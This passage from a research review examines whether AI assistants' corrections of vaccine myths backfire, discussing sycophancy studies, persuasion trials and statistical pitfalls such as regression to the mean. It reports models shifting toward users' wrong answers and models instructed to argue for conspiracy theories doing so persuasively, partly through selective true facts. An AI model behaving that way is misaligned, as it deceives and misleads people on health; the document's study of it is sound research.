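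Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, tested more directly whether assistants give in to people who believe vaccine myths. The researchers work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines, but they took their 11 myths from Germany's public health institute. They sent GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 two messages about each myth. One asked whether the myth was true, and the other claimed that experts agreed it was true and asked for the evidence. Two medical experts, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth.

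The answers were hard to read, however, and harder still when the user sounded convinced, even though such users most need a clear explanation. On the Flesch scale, lower scores mean harder text, and a score of 30 or below suits university graduates. GPT-5's average score fell from 36 for the neutral question to 30 for the believer's request, and Claude's fell from 27 to 21.

Assistants seem to be better at rebutting myths than at giving practical advice. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish and Chinese. On average, the models correctly answered 93.0% of the questions about misconceptions and 82.5% of those about doses and recommendations. In a sample of wrong answers, about half were too general for the vaccine in question. Others were unsafe. One model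 recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over who needed three, and another failed to recognise that pregnancy rules out a live vaccine.

The models in that benchmark are now old, but some of the weakness may remain. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four assistants on 90 multiple-choice questions in March 2026. Gemini got 98% right and ChatGPT 86%. Many users won't catch the mistakes. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a March 2026 KFF poll in which about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional.

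### Whether an assistant gives way

Reis and colleagues tested conversations of only one question and one answer. A determined sceptic can keep arguing, and sycophancy may only appear after several objections. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models moved towards a user's suggested answer even when it was wrong, or changed their position after repeated pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules against sycophancy, but their models may not always follow them.

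People can easily mistake politeness for sycophancy. Isley and colleagues distinguish substantive sycophancy, in which the user's opinion changes the model's judgement, from social sycophancy, in which the model validates or praises the user. Only the substantive kind would leave the myth uncorrected. An assistant could tell the parent whose nephew stopped talking after an injection that the timing would alarm anyone, and still explain that the vaccine was not the cause.

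Isley and colleagues tested the distinction on Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. They took human replies saying that the writer was in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to acknowledge the writer's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the rewritten replies scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy. In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with more receptive versions that kept the verdict. They preferred the receptive versions and thought the writer would be more likely to listen to them.

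That experiment measured what people expected, not whether anybody listened, and moral advice differs from medical fact. The gain was also much smaller for replies originally written by an AI (0.13 points on a seven-point scale) than for those written by humans (1.50 points). Simply telling a model to be more receptive could also make it more deferential. Isley and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model reach its own judgement before it wrote the receptive reply.

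### An assistant told to argue for the false claim

An assistant could also do harm if somebody instructed it to. In January 2026, some of the researchers behind the conspiracy trial published new experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned each person to a conversation with a model that argued either for the theory or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

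| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them, except where the researchers told GPT-4o to stick to accurate arguments. The standard GPT-4o promoted the theories as readily as the version without safeguards. In the first experiment, compared with people whose model argued against the theory, those whose model argued for it rated the model as more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more.

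Lies were only part of the explanation. Most of what GPT-4o said in favour of the theories was accurate, and even when the researchers told it to be truthful, it could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Someone could make vaccines seem frightening in the same way, by citing real reports of side effects without saying how rare they are.

These participants were undecided, so the results don't show how much an AI could harden a committed opponent's views. But many people are undecided about vaccines. KFF's June 2026 poll put 31% of American adults in a "mixed middle" who gave a range of answers about four vaccine myths and were often unsure. Among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines for their children, the share was 45%.

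The experiments also depended on researchers telling the models to mislead and, in most cases, allowing them to lie. When a parent opens an ordinary assistant, it hasn't been given those instructions. The danger is greater if a sceptic chooses an assistant set up to argue against vaccines, or asks an ordinary one to make the strongest case against them. The models that Reis and colleagues tested refused to make such a case, but the researchers made short requests and didn't insist.

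### Why regular users of AI believe more myths

The KFF poll surveyed 2,480 American adults in May 2026. Among the 20% who asked AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% thought it definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never asked. If assistants usually correct vaccine myths, one might expect the people who use them most to believe fewer. The gap was larger for social media, at 37% of weekly users and 16% of those who never used it for health.

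The poll can't show whether AI made people believe the myth, because it surveyed each person only once. It would have produced the same figures if half of the weekly users had believed the myth before consulting an assistant and the answers had reduced that share to 35%.

People who doubt official advice may also be more likely to ask a chatbot instead of a doctor. PBS reports that some people turn to AI for health information because they felt ignored or dismissed by a provider, and that younger and lower-income people are more likely to do so because of cost or trouble getting care. KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider* (2026) found that 39% of adults without a provider they trust believed the myth or leaned towards believing it, compared with 24% of those who had one.

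KFF found that the link with AI use remained after it adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education, party and insurance. But it doesn't list trust in doctors or social media use among its adjustments. Someone who looks for health advice in many places may have picked up the myth from a video and asked the assistant about it later. Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same people over time or, better, by randomly giving some people access to an assistant.

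### The reply from the people who run the trials

The researchers who run persuasion trials accept much of this. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues warn that most of the leading models they tested would mislead people if their designers told them to, but argue that developers can prevent this. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it almost as effective at debunking them. In some of these conversations, the model started to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend.

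GPT-5.2 behaved this way without that instruction. It mostly did not follow the order to promote conspiracy theories, and people assigned to hear it argue for one finished 14 points less convinced of it. The researchers take this as proof that a powerful model can favour the truth, though results from the other three leading models show that developers have to build in the safeguard deliberately.

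They also found that the damage was reversible. After the first experiment, a second conversation told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and finished 5.8 points below where it had started. This is further evidence against backfire, although it helped that the correction came immediately and disclosed the deception. A sceptic who has chosen a misleading assistant may never see a correction.

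Arguments for a theory also affected sharing less than arguments against it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it. The proportion rose by about 9 points each when Claude or Grok argued for it, but neither rise was clearly distinguishable from chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

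None of this shows what sceptics do when they are free to ignore an assistant. The trial of HPV vaccination among Chinese parents comes closest, because parents could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked, and it still had an effect. But that chatbot promoted the vaccine, and most of the parents were already willing to vaccinate. A better test would give several thousand sceptical parents an ordinary assistant, let them ask it whatever they wanted or nothing at all, and count how many of their children were vaccinated a year later.

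## Whether reported backfires are real changes or measurement error

The disagreement about AI corrections starts with how to interpret the older experiments. If corrections in those experiments really turned some people against vaccines, an AI assistant's corrections might too. But people's answers also vary without a correction, more on some questions than others. A question is reliable if people whose views haven't changed answer it the same way again, and many questions about claims people have only half considered are not very reliable.

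### Which claims seem to backfire most

In their 2022 experiments, Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested whether unreliable questions produce more apparent backfires. American adults rated their belief in 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10. After each rating, the corrected group learned whether the claim was true and, if it was false, read a short explanation citing a reputable source. The control group only gave ratings. Everyone rated the same claims again three weeks later.

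The researchers counted a rise of two points or more as a backfire, because someone wavering at 7.5 might answer 7 once and 8 the next time. In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of the corrected group raised their rating of a false claim by that much, compared with 24.0% of the control group. In the second experiment, the figures were 14.1% and 24.8%. (The paper's text reverses the second pair, as its statistical test makes clear.) Significantly more people raised their rating by that much with a correction than without one on none of the 21 claims.

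The share of corrected people whose belief in a claim rose varied from about 3% on some claims to 34% on others. Swire-Thompson and colleagues estimated the reliability of each claim's ratings from how well the control group's first ratings predicted their second, so the corrections could not have affected the estimate. Corrections seemed to backfire more often on claims with less reliable ratings, with a correlation of −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second (−1 would be a perfect inverse correlation). Reliability therefore accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation in backfire rates between claims.

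The worldview account explained the backfires less well. Claims that people considered important were no more likely to backfire, and in the second experiment the claims with the weakest initial belief backfired most. Unfamiliar claims backfired more often, as the familiarity account predicts, but people also answered them less reliably. Once the researchers allowed for reliability, unfamiliarity explained no further variation in the first experiment. In the second it explained a further 7%, compared with 71% for reliability. With only 21 claims, the effects of unfamiliarity and reliability are hard to separate.

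The control group saw each false claim twice without a correction, so repetition may have raised its belief and made the corrections look more effective than they were. The researchers therefore also compared the corrected group's later ratings with the control group's first ones, and the corrected group still believed the claims much less. The only exception was the claim that Marmite contains meat, which the corrected group believed more in one experiment, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the 21 comparisons made.

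A well-written question can still have low reliability, because some people have no settled view on, for example, whether mRNA vaccines alter DNA, and give whatever answer occurs to them. Their answers may reflect real uncertainty, which is different from a belief becoming stronger. The experiments also included few strong opponents of vaccines and measured belief, not willingness to vaccinate.

### How scores move when minds don't

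Regression to the mean follows from low reliability. Someone with an extremely low score probably holds a low opinion, but may also have answered a little below their usual view that day. The next answer is as likely to err upwards as downwards, so on average it will be closer to the middle. If the group's average and spread stay the same, then:

Expected second score = mean + reliability × (first score − mean)

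Suppose people rate a vaccine myth from 0 to 100, with a mean of 40 and a reliability of 0.6.

First score of 10: 40 + 0.6 × (10 − 40) = 22

First score of 80: 40 + 0.6 × (80 − 40) = 64

Nobody here has changed their mind, but if these people had read a correction between the two ratings, it would seem to have backfired among the weak believers and worked well among the strong ones. Without a control group, a trial that recruited people for their strong belief in a myth could therefore seem successful even if the AI assistant had no effect.

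The HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues shows the same thing in real data. In their analysis of the first 930 parents, the expected second score for someone who received no message was 6.01 + 0.83 × the first score. The expected score about two weeks later was therefore 6 for a parent who began at 0 out of 100 and 89 for one who began at 100. Some of these parents may really have changed their minds, but no message from the researchers had prompted them.

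Regression to the mean is not always large. In one of the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, conspiracy believers initially rated their belief at about 81 out of 100. Ratings fell by 1.4 points among those who chatted with the AI about something unrelated and by 14.6 among those whose belief it argued against, so regression could explain only a small part of the larger drop. People gave both ratings in the same sitting and probably remembered their first answer, which would have limited regression.

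Researchers can also reduce the error by asking several questions and averaging the answers. If seven questions each have a reliability of 0.6 and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the average is:

(7 × 0.6) / (1 + 6 × 0.6) = 0.91

Someone who scored 10 on this average would be expected to score about 13 the next time, instead of 22. Ecker and colleagues write that each vaccine backfire they knew of in 2023 had come from a single-question measure. Swire-Thompson and colleagues had earlier reviewed 72 measures from 31 studies and found that single questions made up half of the measures but produced 81% of the reported backfires.

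Regression to the mean can't explain the best-known backfires, including the one Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2014, because those experiments had control groups. In such experiments, unreliable questions make the group averages less stable, so a small experiment is more likely to show a large difference by chance, in either direction.

### Counting the people who got worse

Averages can hide individuals who gave more misinformed answers than they had at the start. Ecker and colleagues counted these people in their 2023 experiment, both just after they had read the material and a week later. The table shows the number of people at each point, calculated from the published percentages.

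| Group | Just after reading | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control (no vaccine information) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Myths paired with facts | 4 of 78 (5%) | 9 of 78 (12%) |

The later figures differ by only one or two people, although on their own they could look like a slight backfire. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points fewer in the corrected group to about 12 more.

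After a week, the share of people who had become more misinformed was also higher for the other three messages (between 15% and 18%) than in the control group (10%), which could be read as evidence of backfire. Across all four messages, the share was 15% (47 of 310 people), and the difference from the control group could easily be due to chance. The control group's own share had halved in a week, and differences of about five points are hard to interpret when the measure varies that much by itself.

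A recent claim of backfire has the same problem. *When Truth Misleads* (Müller and Holzinger, 2026) reports that 39.3% of answers moved away from the truth after conventional fact-checks, which it calls the "backfire rate". In the control group, which read no fact-check, 25.9% did. The study had only 45 participants, all students in Austria, and the average change did not differ significantly between the groups.

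The fact-checks did worst on a true statement about mRNA vaccines and DNA. Students who read the fact-check moved 1.42 points away from the truth on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 in the control group. A gap that large would not often arise by chance, but it comes from 39 students answering one question, and a fact-check of a true statement presumably confirms it instead of correcting a myth. On the study's only false claim, which was about 5G and health, the fact-check group moved 1.00 point towards the truth and the control group 0.32.

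### One split among many

Worldview backfires are especially hard to assess because, as Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out, researchers have found them only in parts of their samples, and not consistently in the same parts. A sample can be divided by politics, education, trust, age or attitude to vaccines. If a correction affects everyone equally and a researcher tries 20 unrelated splits, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is:

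1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A small p-value doesn't remove the problem. In one experiment by Costello and colleagues, the AI conversation lowered women's conspiracy beliefs by 8.3 points more than men's (p = 0.003), but the difference did not appear in three other experiments by the same team. Results can also depend on the choice of measure. The backfire that Prike and colleagues found appeared on only one of their two measures.

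The 2014 result is stronger than most subgroup findings because Nyhan and colleagues had predicted that the correction would make the parents least favourable to vaccines less willing to vaccinate. But they tested whether the effects of four messages on three outcomes varied with parents' attitudes, which makes 12 tests. If those tests were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 46%. They also tested whether the effects varied with trust in health professionals and institutions, and found no consistent pattern.

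The comparison between sceptical and favourable parents is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 57.49, probably because so few favourable parents were reluctant to vaccinate. A few different answers could have changed the estimate for favourable parents a lot.

However, this imprecision concerns whether the correction affected sceptical parents differently from favourable ones. The fall in intention remains, with an odds ratio of 0.52 (0.32 to 0.84) across all parents and 0.36 (0.20 to 0.64) among the least favourable third. If the correction had no effect, a result as extreme as the one for the least favourable third would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. That is hard to dismiss as noise, even allowing for the number of comparisons. It may still be exaggerated, because significant results from fairly small studies tend to overestimate the true effect.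 The real drop, if there is one, is probably smaller than the reported 25 percentage points, and repeating the experiment would show how much smaller.

### Harms that the trials could have missed

Small samples are also a problem for people who think backfire is a myth, because a study that finds no harm may simply have been unable to detect it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

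n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. It was 23.44 points among the first 930 parents in the HPV trial, after adjusting for each parent's earlier answer. The table shows what this means for a drop in willingness to vaccinate on a scale from 0 to 100.

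| Average harm | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 86 |
| 6 points | about 240 |
| 3 points | about 960 |
| 1 point | about 8,600 |

These figures assume that researchers also surveyed people beforehand. Without that earlier survey, the relevant standard deviation would be about 35 points, and detecting a 3-point harm would take more than 2,100 people in each group.

The groups in that analysis had between 223 and 245 parents, enough to detect an average harm of about 6 points. Both chatbots clearly raised intentions immediately after the conversations, which rules out an average harm then. After 45 days, the estimated effect was 3.9 points for the usual chatbot (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 8.9) and 1.8 points for the chattier one (−2.7 to 6.2). Any average harm was therefore probably no more than about 1 point for the usual chatbot and 3 points for the chattier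 one. But only 671 of the 930 parents were in the 45-day analysis, and the missing parents may have reacted differently.

The trial is also somewhat reassuring about sceptics. Just under half of the parents had not been vaccinated against COVID-19 themselves. Among them, the intention to give a child the HPV vaccine rose by 11.4 points (6.4 to 16.3) straight after using the usual chatbot and by 7.1 points (2.9 to 11.3) after using the chattier one. An average backfire in this group is therefore very unlikely, at least in the short term.

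Showing that sceptics react no worse than other people is much harder. Detecting a 10-point difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point effect in the whole sample, or about 340 in each group. Sample size also limits the finding by Costello and colleagues that an AI told only to inform people did about as well as one told to persuade them. Their first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the conversation's total effect.

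The trials could also have missed serious harm to a few people. If 5% of parents became 40 points less willing to vaccinate and the rest didn't change, the average would fall by only 2 points, and detecting that would take more than 2,000 people in each group. If the other 95% became 10 points more willing, the average would rise by 7.5 points and the chatbot would appear to work.

A fall in actual vaccination would be even harder to detect, because so few people get vaccinated during a short trial. Suppose 5% of children would get the vaccine without a message, and a badly judged conversation cut that to 3%. A trial would need about 1,500 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. None of the chatbot trials that counted vaccinations had groups that large.

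## Which conditions would make an AI correction backfire

Researchers don't know what would make a correction backfire in rare cases. The leaflet experiments suggest it might happen when a correction threatens readers' identity, introduces a new myth, frightens them or comes from a source they distrust. An AI assistant's correction might also backfire if the model pushes too hard, offers no evidence or gets its facts wrong. Researchers have tested most of these conditions, but more often with conspiracy theories or politics than with vaccines.

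### Changing one feature of the conversation at a time

The most thorough tests are in *Just the Facts*. Costello and colleagues studied 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. On average, they rated their belief at just over 80 out of 100. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 of them talked to GPT-4. One group had the standard dialogue, in which the model used facts to argue against the person's own reasons. The researchers changed one thing for each of the other groups.

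| What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard dialogue) | 333 | 10.9 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 127 | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Told the AI not to use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

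Two other groups had the standard dialogue but answered the belief questions in a slightly different form. Their belief fell by 13.3 and 10.3 points.

Belief fell by about as much as usual in both the debate group and the warning group, even though a debate gives people a side to defend and a warning gives them a reason to resist. If people hold their beliefs more firmly when they feel under attack, belief should have risen in those two groups, or at least fallen much less.

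These comparisons could detect only large differences, so a warning might still weaken a correction by a few points. But a correction backfires only if belief rises, and belief fell in the group that received the warning (by about 6 to 12 points, 95% confidence interval). The first experiment had no control group, so regression to the mean may account for part of every fall in the table. That part is unlikely to be large, because belief fell by only 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

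Only the ban on evidence made a clear difference. The model could still say that the theory was false, but it had to persuade people without facts, counter-arguments or logic. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups. It used analogies and appealed to people's feelings, for instance by asking them to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. If regression to the mean was about as large as in the second experiment, these appeals lowered belief by only two or three points.

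An emotional appeal without evidence had almost no effect, but it didn't backfire on average. That result is only loosely relevant to the photographs and stories of sick children that seemed to backfire in the leaflet experiments, because sympathy for the victims of 9/11 doesn't make people nervous about an injection. An AI assistant could easily describe a child's death from measles to a worried parent, and nobody seems to have tested what effect that has.

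Corrections may also have backfired for some individuals without this showing in the averages. Among 1,058 people in the groups that heard evidence, 474 gave the same rating as before or a higher one. This figure combines people who didn't change their rating with people who became more convinced, and there was no control group to compare it with. Many of the 474 complained that the AI was biased or that its answers lacked depth or evidence.

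The second experiment tested whether it matters that people can argue back. GPT-5.2 held the standard dialogue with 336 people and sent 364 others a single message that answered their reasons. Another 203 chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. The share of the dialogue's effect that the single message kept was therefore:

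(11.8 − 1.4) / (14.6 − 1.4) = 0.79

The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 101%. The dialogue probably did a little better than the message, but it should have done worse if arguing back let believers rehearse their objections and talk themselves further into the theory.

People were, however, more likely to quit a dialogue: about 5% of those who started one left before the final question, compared with under 1% of those who got the single message. The results hardly changed when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief. The gap was wider in the HPV trial with parents in three countries. An earlier paper on that trial, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), reports that 72 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot opened the survey but left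 without answering the main question, compared with 9 of the 325 assigned to the official material. They may have been bored, since typing takes more effort than reading. But if some left because the chatbot annoyed them, quitting may be a more common reaction to an unwelcome correction than believing the myth more.

### Beliefs that matter to people and their friends

If the worldview account is right, corrections are most likely to backfire among people who care most about the belief. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 9.8 points relative to the control group among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world, and by 14.7 points among everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but there was a similar one in the 2024 conspiracy trial, so corrections probably are less effective for beliefs that people care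 about more.

Participants also reported how many of their friends and relatives agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group. This group might have been expected to defend the theory harder, because giving up a belief that friends and relatives share can strain those relationships.

Vaccines may be a harder case. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that the most popular topic in the 2024 trial was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, while only about 8% of participants discussed a theory about health. People can change their minds about Kennedy without having to do anything about it, but a mother who has already refused the MMR vaccine for one child would have to accept that she put that child at risk for no reason.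 None of these experiments selected people with that much at stake.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tried to provoke a sense of identity threat directly. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed the belief with GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, beside a politician from that party.

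Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who read no warning and by 0.86 among those who read the strongest one. The strongest warning therefore reduced the effect by about 28%. People who read it also wrote more and argued more with the model, as the worldview account predicts, but on average they still finished less convinced than they had started.

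Everyone in this experiment had a conversation about their own mistaken belief, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 0.3 points, the conversation's real effect would be 0.90 points without the warning and 0.56 with it, a reduction of 38%. The conversation with the warning would have backfired only if regression exceeded 0.86 points in a single sitting, which is hard to believe.

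Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report the one contrary result in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a chatbot that favoured cuts, one that favoured increases or a neutral one. All three used the same accurate facts, but the two partisan chatbots appealed to different values. On average, people moved towards their chatbot's view. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. The researchers report that these people's original positions hardened.

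Wise and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and 178 of their 514 recruits dropped out or did not finish properly. The share whose views hardened is also hard to interpret until someone compares it with the share who moved the same way after talking to the neutral chatbot. More importantly, the experiment did not test factual corrections, since there is no factually right amount to spend on defence. If the result holds up, it suggests that moralising can backfire. An assistant that tells a parent what the autism studies found is making a factual correction, but if it adds that responsible parents vaccinate, it is also judging the parent, and that judgement may cause the backfire.

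### Distrust of the AI and of the people behind the evidence

A sceptic might also reject a correction because it comes from a machine. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that trust in AI mattered only somewhat. The conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about two points to the effect.

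People with little trust in AI may differ from others in many ways, so a better test is to vary who participants think they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with an expert, though all of them were talking to GPT-4o. The label made no detectable difference. Nearly half of the "expert" group later wrote about their partner as if it were human, while about a fifth suspected an AI.

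This experiment also covered mistaken beliefs that don't involve a plot, such as pseudoscientific claims. Belief in those fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. A parent who thinks MMR causes autism may believe in a cover-up, or may have noticed a child's symptoms soon after an injection and wrongly concluded that the vaccine caused them. In the second case, the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much a correction would reduce the parent's belief.

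Ballot and colleagues studied a topic closer to vaccine scepticism and found a different effect of labels. Their 554 participants, from the United States and Britain, all had negative attitudes to the COVID vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about COVID. Those who knew they were arguing with an AI (Claude Sonnet 4) became 7.1 points less confident in their theory, while a control group became 0.8 points more confident. Those who thought they were arguing with a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker became about 13 points less confident. People saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a greater threat to their freedom to decide.

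The two experiments may disagree because people are warier of AI on health questions, or because attitudes to AI have become more negative. The disagreement may also arise because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more trusting people in that group. In an earlier and much smaller study, Lu and colleagues told students either that ChatGPT was more credible or that it was less credible before they asked it about flu vaccination. What the students were told made no difference to how much their misconceptions fell.

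The disagreement hardly matters for backfire, though, because even in the experiment where the AI label did the most damage, people hostile to a vaccine came to believe the conspiracy theory less on average. Their reactions varied almost three times as widely as those of the control group, so some may have come to believe it more. The experiment also measured only belief in the theory, so some of these people may have given it up but disliked the vaccine as much as before.

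Distrust of institutions is harder to overcome because the evidence comes from those institutions. This may be why, in the trial of 743 vaccine sceptics, ChatGPT had little effect on people who mistrusted institutions. Müller and Holzinger argue that such people take an official correction as proof of the conspiracy, so it backfires, but their own experiment doesn't support this. Conventional fact-checks did worst among the students who trusted institutions most, though with only 45 students that may be chance.

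### Tailoring a message to the wrong thing

One sizeable experiment has reported a backfire from vaccine corrections written by generative AI. In *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*, Lu (2025; not the Lu who studied flu vaccination) randomly assigned 1,435 American adults to read one of four messages. One was a good general correction of vaccine myths, and one had nothing to do with vaccines. An AI wrote the other two, tailoring one to extraverts and the other to people with pseudoscientific beliefs.

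The message aimed at extraverts lowered belief in the myths about as well as the general correction did, especially among extraverts, but it didn't improve attitudes to vaccination. The message aimed at people with pseudoscientific beliefs didn't lower belief in the myths, and in some cases it made attitudes to vaccines more negative among those who held such beliefs most strongly.

This is a reason for caution, but the finding rests on a small subgroup, as backfire findings usually do. About 360 people received each message, and only some of them believed strongly in pseudoscience. The messages were also fixed, so readers could not question them.

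If the effect is real, the tailoring may have caused it. A message designed to appeal to someone's faith in natural remedies might remind them of that faith just before they rate a vaccine. Costello and colleagues instead tailored their corrections by answering the reasons each person had given. Both methods count as "personalised", but only the second gives people evidence they were missing. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could use either method. It can address a parent's worry about seizures, for example, but it might do better not to frame the facts to appeal to the parent's belief in homeopathy.

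### A second myth in the same conversation

A correction can cause familiarity backfire only if it introduces a myth or makes the myth more familiar. In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,576 American parents, none of whom had an eligible child fully vaccinated against HPV. Some saw a mock Reddit post claiming that the vaccine causes multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases, followed by a correction from an account called "AI_checker". A control group saw neither.

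Parents who saw the post and the correction scored 3.53 on a five-point scale of accuracy, where 5 means the parent was sure the claim was false. The control group, who saw neither, scored 3.26. The correction therefore more than offset any harm the post did to accuracy, although attitudes to the vaccine stayed the same. When the same correction came from an ordinary user, parents scored 3.34, which was not reliably better than the control group.

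Other parents saw the conversation continue, with a new user replying that children who aren't having sex don't need protection from a sexually transmitted disease. Some then saw the AI account answer this point, some saw it repeat its first correction and some saw another user answer. None of these groups ended up with reliably more or less accurate beliefs than the control group, who had seen nothing, and their attitudes to the vaccine didn't differ either. Beliefs about the second claim were least accurate among parents who saw the AI account repeat itself (3.45, compared with 3.58 in the control group), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

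So a second myth seems to cancel the benefit of correcting the first without making parents worse off. However, the researchers questioned parents immediately, while familiarity backfire should appear later, once people have forgotten the correction. The parents were also watching other people argue, and nobody has tested what happens when a parent asks an assistant about autism and gets an unrequested list of other myths.

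### When nothing the person says is false

The reply about children who aren't having sex is awkward to correct because its factual part may well be true. The mistake is in the conclusion, since the vaccine works best before any contact with the virus. Much vaccine scepticism has this form. An assistant can tell a parent that MMR doesn't cause autism, but if the parent says that a neighbour's son had a seizure a few days after the injection, that may be true.

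True but misleading material may also matter more than false claims. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026) cites research on social media which found that accurate posts that raised doubts about vaccines did 46 times as much to spread scepticism as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Far more people saw the accurate posts. If that is typical, most experiments on backfire have tested corrections of the less influential kind of content.

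Li and colleagues divide this content into misused statistics and personal stories. For misused statistics, the assistant should supply the missing context, such as how common an illness is among unvaccinated people. Personal stories are more delicate, because an answer full of numbers can sound uncaring or disbelieving. Li and colleagues suggest acknowledging the experience and offering a different story alongside it.

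This advice fits poorly with the conspiracy experiments, in which belief fell further when the AI used more facts, while building rapport or telling stories made no difference. But those participants were mostly talking about public events rather than their own families, so it is unclear whether facts also work best for someone describing their own child. Li and colleagues asked 550 people to write replies to sceptical posts, and those who had help from an AI rated their own replies as more effective (about 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.7). The researchers did not show the replies to any sceptics, so their study can't answer this question either.

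The worst response would probably be to treat a true story as a myth. Fever after the MMR vaccine occasionally causes a seizure. Parents who know their child had one after the vaccine, and then read that vaccines don't cause seizures, have good grounds to distrust everything else the assistant tells them. That backfire would be rational, like the one Prike and colleagues found when officials issued self-serving denials.

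Sometimes neither the AI nor the user has the facts yet. When a child dies shortly after a vaccination, rumours can spread for days before doctors know the cause. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied two comparable situations, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within 11 days of each event, they recruited Americans who already believed in a conspiracy behind it (472 after the attempt on Trump and 1,042 after Kirk's death).

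Conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in their own theories by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a plain list of the known facts. After the attack on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than it does when discussing older conspiracy theories. It spent more time urging people not to jump to conclusions, asking them questions and pointing them to reliable sources.

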